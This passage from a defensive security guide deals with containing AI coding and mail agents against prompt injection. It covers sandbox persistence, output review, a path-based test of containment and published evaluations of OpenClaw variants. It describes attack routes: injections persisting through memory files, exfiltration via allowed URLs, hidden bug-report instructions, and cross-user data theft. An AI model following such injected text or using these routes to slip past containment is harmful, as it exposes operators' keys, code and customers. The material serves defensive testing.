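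The operator also has to consider who can change a tool. Anthropic notes that a team can read a local tool's code and pin its version, whereas the company behind a remote tool can change its behaviour after the team has approved it. Anthropic also recommends trying an unfamiliar tool on fake data first. Neither precaution makes the tool's output trustworthy, because a legitimate tool can still return a poisoned document.

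### What survives when the sandbox is gone

Many operators discard the sandbox after each task, which removes background programs, altered interpreters and forgotten secrets. NVIDIA recommends managing sandboxes this way so that code and secrets don't accumulate. But discarding the sandbox doesn't remove anything that also exists outside it.

| What the agent left behind | After the operator deletes the sandbox |
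|---|---|
| A changed program or hook in the sandbox's own files | Gone |
| The same file in a folder shared with the host | Remains, and a host program may already have run it |
| Memory and instruction files on lasting storage | Remain, and the next sandbox loads them |
| A scheduled job on the gateway | Remains and keeps running |
| A change that a helper or outside service made | Remains |
| Code, documents or messages that the user keeps | Remain, outside any sandbox |

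*ZoneClaw* (2026) tests whether an injection can still cause harm after its original container is gone. After the injection, it starts a new container and a new OpenClaw process with no conversation history, and carries over only the agent's saved text files. If the later attack works, those files must have carried it. An operator who discards containers but reconnects the same memory folder has the same setup.

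Cowork can connect a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Even with the last option, the agent can add a file that another program trusts. Using a read-only folder for inputs and an empty writable folder for results is safer, as long as no program on the host automatically opens or scans the results folder.

### Reviewing and transferring the results

The user has to keep some output, or the agent's work would be useless. NVIDIA's guidance leaves inaccurate or manipulated output to the user, so the team needs its own procedure for moving work out of the sandbox. For a code change, it could work like this:

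1. The assistant works on a separate copy of the repository. Software exports only the differences from the original and refuses links and unexpected file types.
2. The software flags changes to configuration, build instructions, installation scripts and the list of outside packages. Any of these requires a second reviewer.
3. A person reads the changes in a viewer that doesn't load the project's settings or run its code.
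4. A fresh sandbox with no secrets builds and tests the result.
5. Software confirms that the version about to enter the main repository is the one the person reviewed.

A developer who opens the project in a full editor before reviewing its configuration may run a harmful setting. Donenfeld and Vanunu recommend reviewing configuration changes as strictly as source code. Cohen and colleagues also want tools to record whether a user, a repository or an agent created each file, which would help a reviewer distinguish a hook the agent added from settings the team wrote.

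Documents need a different check, because the person who reads them may act on them. If the assistant's summary of the mail includes an instruction to change a supplier's bank details, the administrator becomes the trusted reader outside the sandbox. Careful reading won't reveal a false account number, so the administrator has to compare it with the supplier's existing record or phone the supplier on a known number. In the expense example from *MemHarmBench*, software could take the recipient from the expense record instead of letting the agent choose it.

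Reviewers can't check everything this closely, so the team should reserve such checks for payments, permissions, contact details and anything that another program will run. A spelling correction in the documentation needs only a quick look. Reviewers can still miss a small, deliberate flaw in a long code change, and the tests will pass if none of them checks for it. So the account that runs the finished code needs narrow permissions too, as the assistant's sandbox did.

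## How can you tell whether containment is sufficient?

To judge whether containment is sufficient, a team has to take each thing it wants to protect and look for a way an attacker could still reach it. Counting the controls isn't enough, because an attacker might get around a sandbox, an allowlist, approvals and accounts with limited permissions even when the team uses all of them.

### A test for one asset at a time

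The test assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent, so the model's own resistance to injection counts for nothing. For each asset, such as the deploy key, the team works through five steps:

1. Write down what would count as harm. For a key, that means disclosure or misuse.
2. List every source that untrusted people can write to, including email, web pages, public issues and outside packages.
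3. Draw an arrow for every flow that the system permits: from a source into a runtime, from a runtime into a file, memory or ticket, from a file to the program that later opens it, and from a runtime to a service. Label each arrow with an operation, because proposing a code change and releasing one can do very different damage.
4. Find the checks that would refuse the harmful use of each arrow.
5. Cross out an arrow only if its check meets all three of these conditions:
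   - No request can get to the other side without passing the check.
   - The agent can't change the check or its rules.
   - The decision doesn't depend on anything the attacker can write.

Containment is sufficient for the asset if no route from an untrusted source to the harm remains. If E is the set of permitted flows and C the set that the team has crossed out, then for every untrusted source u and asset a:

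E \ C contains no path from u to a

A single remaining path fails the test, however many others the team has closed.

The third condition rules out many checks that look strong. A permission check passes if it uses the account ID from the chat service, which the sender can't choose, but fails if it uses the display name. An approval prompt fails if it relies on the agent's explanation. Human review usually meets the condition only in part, because the attacker may have shaped the text or code under review. A reviewer on a path therefore reduces the risk but doesn't justify crossing out the arrow.

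Third-party skills are an easily forgotten source of vulnerabilities. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco count in which 26% of about 31,000 public skills contained at least one vulnerability. The team should also write its assumptions beside each result, for example that the hypervisor has no exploitable flaw, so that it knows which results to revisit when an assumption turns out to be false.

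### The reference monitor

The first two conditions come from a problem the US Air Force had in 1972, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. Until then it had mostly protected its computers by keeping outsiders away from them, which doesn't help against a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can run any program. A hijacked agent with a shell is in much the same position as that user.

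*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every such attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The last requirement lets people verify that the monitor works. A team can read every rule in a short proxy policy, but it has little hope of checking every path through a gateway that supports dozens of chat services and tools.

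Anderson adds that any program exempt from the checks becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. His example is a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program within its own memory. The operating system ran with that check off while working on a user's behalf, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. An agent's mail and web tools create the same problem when they run on the gateway, outside the sandbox.

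The reference monitor relies on the system having correctly identified every user. That assumption is less reliable for an agent, because the text that shapes a request may come from someone other than the sender. The third condition compensates for this.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned similar experience into eight design principles. Several of them bear directly on the test:

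- **Complete mediation** requires a check on every access, and a foolproof way to identify where each request came from. If the system remembers an earlier decision, it has to update it when someone's authority changes.
- **Fail-safe defaults** refuse whatever nobody has explicitly permitted. A mistake then usually blocks legitimate work, which people notice, whereas a gap in a list of bans can stay unnoticed for years.
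- **Economy of mechanism** keeps the design small enough to inspect.
- **Separation of privilege** requires two keys held by different people or programs, so that no single accident or deception is enough.
- **Least privilege** gives each program and user only the access that the job needs, which limits the damage when a check fails.
- **Least common mechanism** keeps to a minimum what several users share and all depend on. A gateway that serves everyone does the opposite.

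These principles are standard teaching material. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reprints the original page for a computer security course. Practitioners have adopted them more selectively. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) finds that least privilege and separation of privilege became staples, while simplicity and complete mediation "have failed to thrive". The sufficiency test depends most on the latter two.

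### Three versions of the team's assistant

In the first version, everyone messages one assistant on one gateway. It has no sandbox, and a person approves each shell command.

The second version keeps the shared gateway but runs commands in a sandbox that can connect only to listed domains. The sandbox contains the repository and the deploy key, because the assistant still makes releases.

The third version divides the work:

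- The support mailbox has a separate reader and actor, and the reader passes the actor only a ticket number and a category. The reader also drafts a reply, which software copies into the ticket without showing it to another model.
- The staff's coding assistant can't read tickets. It works on a disposable copy of the repository in a microVM, and a credential proxy on the host lets it fetch code and propose changes from the company's account.
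- The contractor has a separate gateway with its own account.
- A release service holds the deploy key and releases only a version that a second person has approved.

The table applies the test to four harms.

| Harm | Approvals only | Sandbox and domain allowlist | Split runtimes and credential proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the deploy key | Open: file and web tools don't need command approval | Open: the sandbox contains the key, and an attacker's account at the code-hosting service can receive it | Closed if the isolation holds: no agent's runtime contains the key |
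| Theft of source code | Open: by the same route | Open: by the same route | Reduced: pasted text can still steer the coding assistant, and the contractor may read the code |
| Destructive command | Open: an approver can misjudge a command | Partly open: the host's files are safe, but the key opens the production servers | Reduced: a harmful change has to get through review |
| False reply to a customer | Open: the mail tool doesn't need command approval | Open: the mail tool runs outside the sandbox | Reduced: a colleague sends each reply but may believe a false draft |

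Command approvals fail all three conditions. Other tools reach the same files without approval, an approved command can edit the approval settings, and the approver may base the decision on text the attacker supplied.

The second version protects the gateway's machine much better, but its rules still let the assistant read the key and contact a service where the attacker has an account. Moving the key into a separate release service would stop the attacker from stealing it through the sandbox. The administrator would then have to check that no tool on the gateway can read the key either.

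In the third version, the customer's email can't reach the coding assistant unless someone copies it there. If the developer pastes in the customer's "steps to reproduce the bug", the attacker may take over the coding assistant but will have few ways to send data out. One remaining way is to put the data in the addresses of documentation pages the assistant is allowed to request, which works if the attacker can read a site's logs.

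Unlike the customer, the contractor is supposed to read the code, and no sandbox can let someone read a file and also prevent them from copying it. The team can only give the contractor's assistant access to fewer repositories. Whether containment is sufficient depends on the source of the threat as well as the asset, so the same arrangement can protect the code fairly well from a customer but hardly at all from a contractor.

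Similarly, Anderson thought an operator could secure a computer of his day if users only ran fixed queries, even though the same machine was unsafe for users who could write programs. The mail reader has a narrow job for the same reason.

The third version passes the test outright for only one of the four harms, but it is still usable. The team can restore deleted files from a backup that no agent can reach, and it can correct most false replies, so it should focus further effort on the source code first.

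### Layers that fail together

The second version has several layers: a sandbox, an allowlist and perhaps different permissions for each sender. If they all take their settings from the gateway's configuration, an attacker who can change that configuration can defeat them all at once.

Suppose each of two layers fails against 10% of attackers, which would mean 1% for both if the failures were independent. Let s be the share of attackers who can exploit a weakness common to both layers, and let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that each layer fails for reasons of its own. Then:

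P(both fail) = s + (1 − s) × q₁ × q₂

If 5% of attackers can exploit a weakness that both layers share (s), and each layer fails against 10% of attackers in total, then each layer's separate flaws let through about 5.3% of the remaining attackers (q₁ and q₂). Both layers then fail against about 5.3% of all attackers, more than five times the 1% for independent layers. Removing every separate flaw would lower that combined failure rate only to 5%, so the team would do better to remove the shared weakness.

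A team can find weaknesses that its containment checks share by listing what each check relies on, such as a kernel, a configuration file, an administrator's account, a model or a person. If two checks rely on the same item, an attack on that item can defeat both. For example, an injection that works on an agent may also work on a classifier built on the same model.

Two human approvers provide separation of privilege only if one deception can't mislead both. If both read only the agent's summary of a change, a false summary may mislead them both. One of them should look at the actual change, or compare the important facts with a record that the agent can't edit.

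### When every check works

Suppose a customer falsely reports that the login page rejects valid passwords. The developer asks the coding assistant to make the password check more tolerant. The change looks reasonable, so a colleague approves it and the release service deploys it. Attackers can now log in with passwords that are nearly right, even though every account involved in the change had the necessary permission and every safeguard worked as designed.

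A reference monitor wouldn't prevent this, because it decides whether a user may write to a file, not whether the new contents are wise. Another layer that examines the same permission would give the same answer. The team has three better options:

- It can narrow the operation. If the assistant may edit the login page's text but not its password check, the request needs a different route.
- It can compare the claim with a record that the attacker can't write. The server's own logs would show whether valid passwords were failing.
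- It can make the action easy to undo. A service can hide deleted files for 30 days before erasing them, and a release can go to a few servers first.

If none of these is practical, the path stays open, and someone with the authority to accept the loss should decide whether the task is worth the risk.

### Running a hostile program in the agent's place

Saltzer and Schroeder point out that normal use doesn't reveal flaws that leave improper access routes open, because people doing normal work don't try those routes. The team could therefore use its assistant for a year without problems and learn nothing about how well it is contained.

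A test that asks the model to misbehave isn't much better, because the model may refuse and never test the boundary. The team should instead run a test program where the agent normally runs, with the same account, files, tools and tokens, and have it try each arrow on the map. They should run this test on a separate copy of the system that holds only invented data.

| Path | Harmless attempt | Where to look for the result |
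|---|---|---|
| Reading a secret | Open a decoy key stored where a real one might be | The host's record of file accesses |
| Sending data out | Send a marked string to a server that the team owns, through every tool and by name lookup | That server's logs |
| Misusing an allowed service | Upload a marked file to a second account that the team owns | The second account |
| Changing the limits | Add a harmless entry to the policy | The policy in force after a restart |
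| Leaving something behind | Save a marked note, then delete the sandbox | New sessions, other people's sessions, tickets and backups |
| Using a trusted program | Leave a settings file that would only record the time | Whether a program on the host records it |

Marked data consists of unique strings, so a copy found outside a boundary shows that data has crossed it. A search will miss a string that a program has compressed or encoded. A decoy key helps here because the team can set an alert for any attempt to use it, whatever route it took. The team should also compare the amount of data that left with the amount it expected.

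Evidence that containment is sufficient has to come from outside the agent. Pirch and colleagues tested four agents using a monitor in the operating system's kernel, because an agent's reply doesn't reliably show what happened and a later action can undo an earlier one. The monitor also had to follow child processes and containers, which a simpler version would have missed. They restored each virtual machine to a saved state before every attempt so that one test couldn't affect the next.

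Each attempt should also be run once with the allowlist switched off, as a control. Otherwise, if the marked string fails to arrive, the team can't tell whether the allowlist blocked it or the test program is broken. The team should then confirm that the assistant can still do its normal work, because a sandbox that blocks everything would pass every other test.

Even a thorough test covers only the routes that someone thought of. Anderson was sceptical of "tiger teams", groups that the military hired to break into its systems. Their results depended heavily on who was in the team, and if a team found nothing, the system's security remained unknown. He noted that no such team was known to have failed. A team therefore needs both the map, to support the claim that it has considered every route, and the test program, to check whether the map matches the system.

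The result applies only to the configuration tested. By May 2026, according to Pirch and colleagues, OpenClaw had accumulated more than 100 published vulnerabilities in about six months. The team should repeat the tests after any update and whenever it adds a tool, skill, domain or person, and include one test with the proxy shut down.

### Separating refusal from containment in published tests

Most published evaluations send attacks through a live model, so two things determine the result:

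P(harm) = P(the model attempts it) × P(the system permits it | the model attempts it)

A successful attack proves that a path was open. A failed one may mean that the boundary held, or only that the model declined.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, tested OpenClaw and five products based on it with 205 cases. The cases fall into 13 categories that follow the course of an intrusion, from reconnaissance through credential theft to data destruction. Over more than 1,200 rounds, the overall success rates were 16% for MaxClaw, 19% for OpenClaw, 30% for ArkClaw, 41% for KimiClaw, 50% for AutoClaw and 55% for QClaw.

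Those totals are a poor measure of containment. Most of the cases instruct the agent to do something harmful, so a cautious model scores well regardless of the system it runs on. The totals also count minor actions alongside serious ones. For example, listing a machine's network interfaces counts as successful reconnaissance, although an administrator might ask for the same list.

The comparisons of models and products are more useful. The researchers ran OpenClaw with two models, one of which, Kimi K2.5, also runs KimiClaw. The table gives the number of successful attacks.

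| Category | Cases | OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | KimiClaw with Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | 14 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Sending data out | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Moving to other machines | 12 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Preparing attack resources | 14 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| All categories | 205 | 40 | 50 | 84 |

OpenClaw lost no credentials with GPT-5.4 mini, but Kimi K2.5 obtained them in four cases on the same framework. If the two set-ups were otherwise alike, the credentials were within reach of both models and GPT-5.4 mini's refusals protected them, so an operator who changed the model would lose that protection.

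The difference between OpenClaw and KimiClaw can't come from the model, and Wang and colleagues attribute it to KimiClaw's tools and more permissive runtime. But the difference doesn't measure isolation alone, because the two products may give the model different instructions, and KimiClaw's web page rejects messages that contain certain sensitive words. Such a filter can block a test attack without removing the weakness the attack targets.

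A few cases are direct evidence of weak containment. In two, file operations reached locations outside OpenClaw's workspace. In another, the agent printed a private key in its reply, so it must have had access to the key.

Pirch and colleagues came closer to testing containment. They treated the model as untrusted and chose 16 attacks to test particular protections, such as isolation between users or limits on network access. They tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked. OpenClaw, mostly with its recommended settings, failed to stop any of the 16. IronClaw and Nanobot each failed to stop seven, though some attacks didn't apply to them.

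NemoClaw, which puts the whole agent in a sandbox, stopped the theft of credentials and requests to arbitrary web addresses, but 11 of the 16 attacks still worked. Most of these took place inside the sandbox, where one user's session could read another's and one skill could read another's files. None of the four agents blocked messages to people it had no reason to contact or prevented the theft of another user's data.

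Even here, the attacks worked only if the model cooperated. Pirch and colleagues repeated them on IronClaw with other models, and GPT-5.5 did not steal another user's data within their budget. IronClaw's boundary hadn't changed, and runs with other models had already shown that it allowed the theft.

A penetration test can leave the model out entirely. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM researchers carried out in 2025 on commercial agent products. The second product let customers build agents and write tools for them. Its debugging feature ran a customer's code directly, without a model, so nothing the researchers found there depended on whether a model would refuse.

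The container did little to confine that code. It allowed any outgoing connection, filtered few system calls, and held certificates and details of internal services. Some data also survived from one container to the next, so one customer might have been able to read what another had left.

The first product proposed fixes for reported bugs. Anyone who could file a bug report could hide instructions in it that the model read but people didn't see on the page. With such instructions, the researchers could run their own commands and access copies of other customers' repositories.

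That product's developers relied on three protections, each insufficient for a different reason. They treated a repository owner's decision to send a report to the agent as consent to everything that followed, but the owner couldn't see the hidden text. They allowed only listed commands, but some of those commands could start others that the filter didn't check. They also relied on their existing cloud monitoring, which raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

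Eykholt and colleagues attacked two products and chose the targets themselves, so their results can't show how common these weaknesses are. They reported the flaws to the developers but don't name the products, so customers can't check whether the flaws were fixed. Customers can still ask any vendor what the agent's code could reach if the model did exactly what an attacker wanted.
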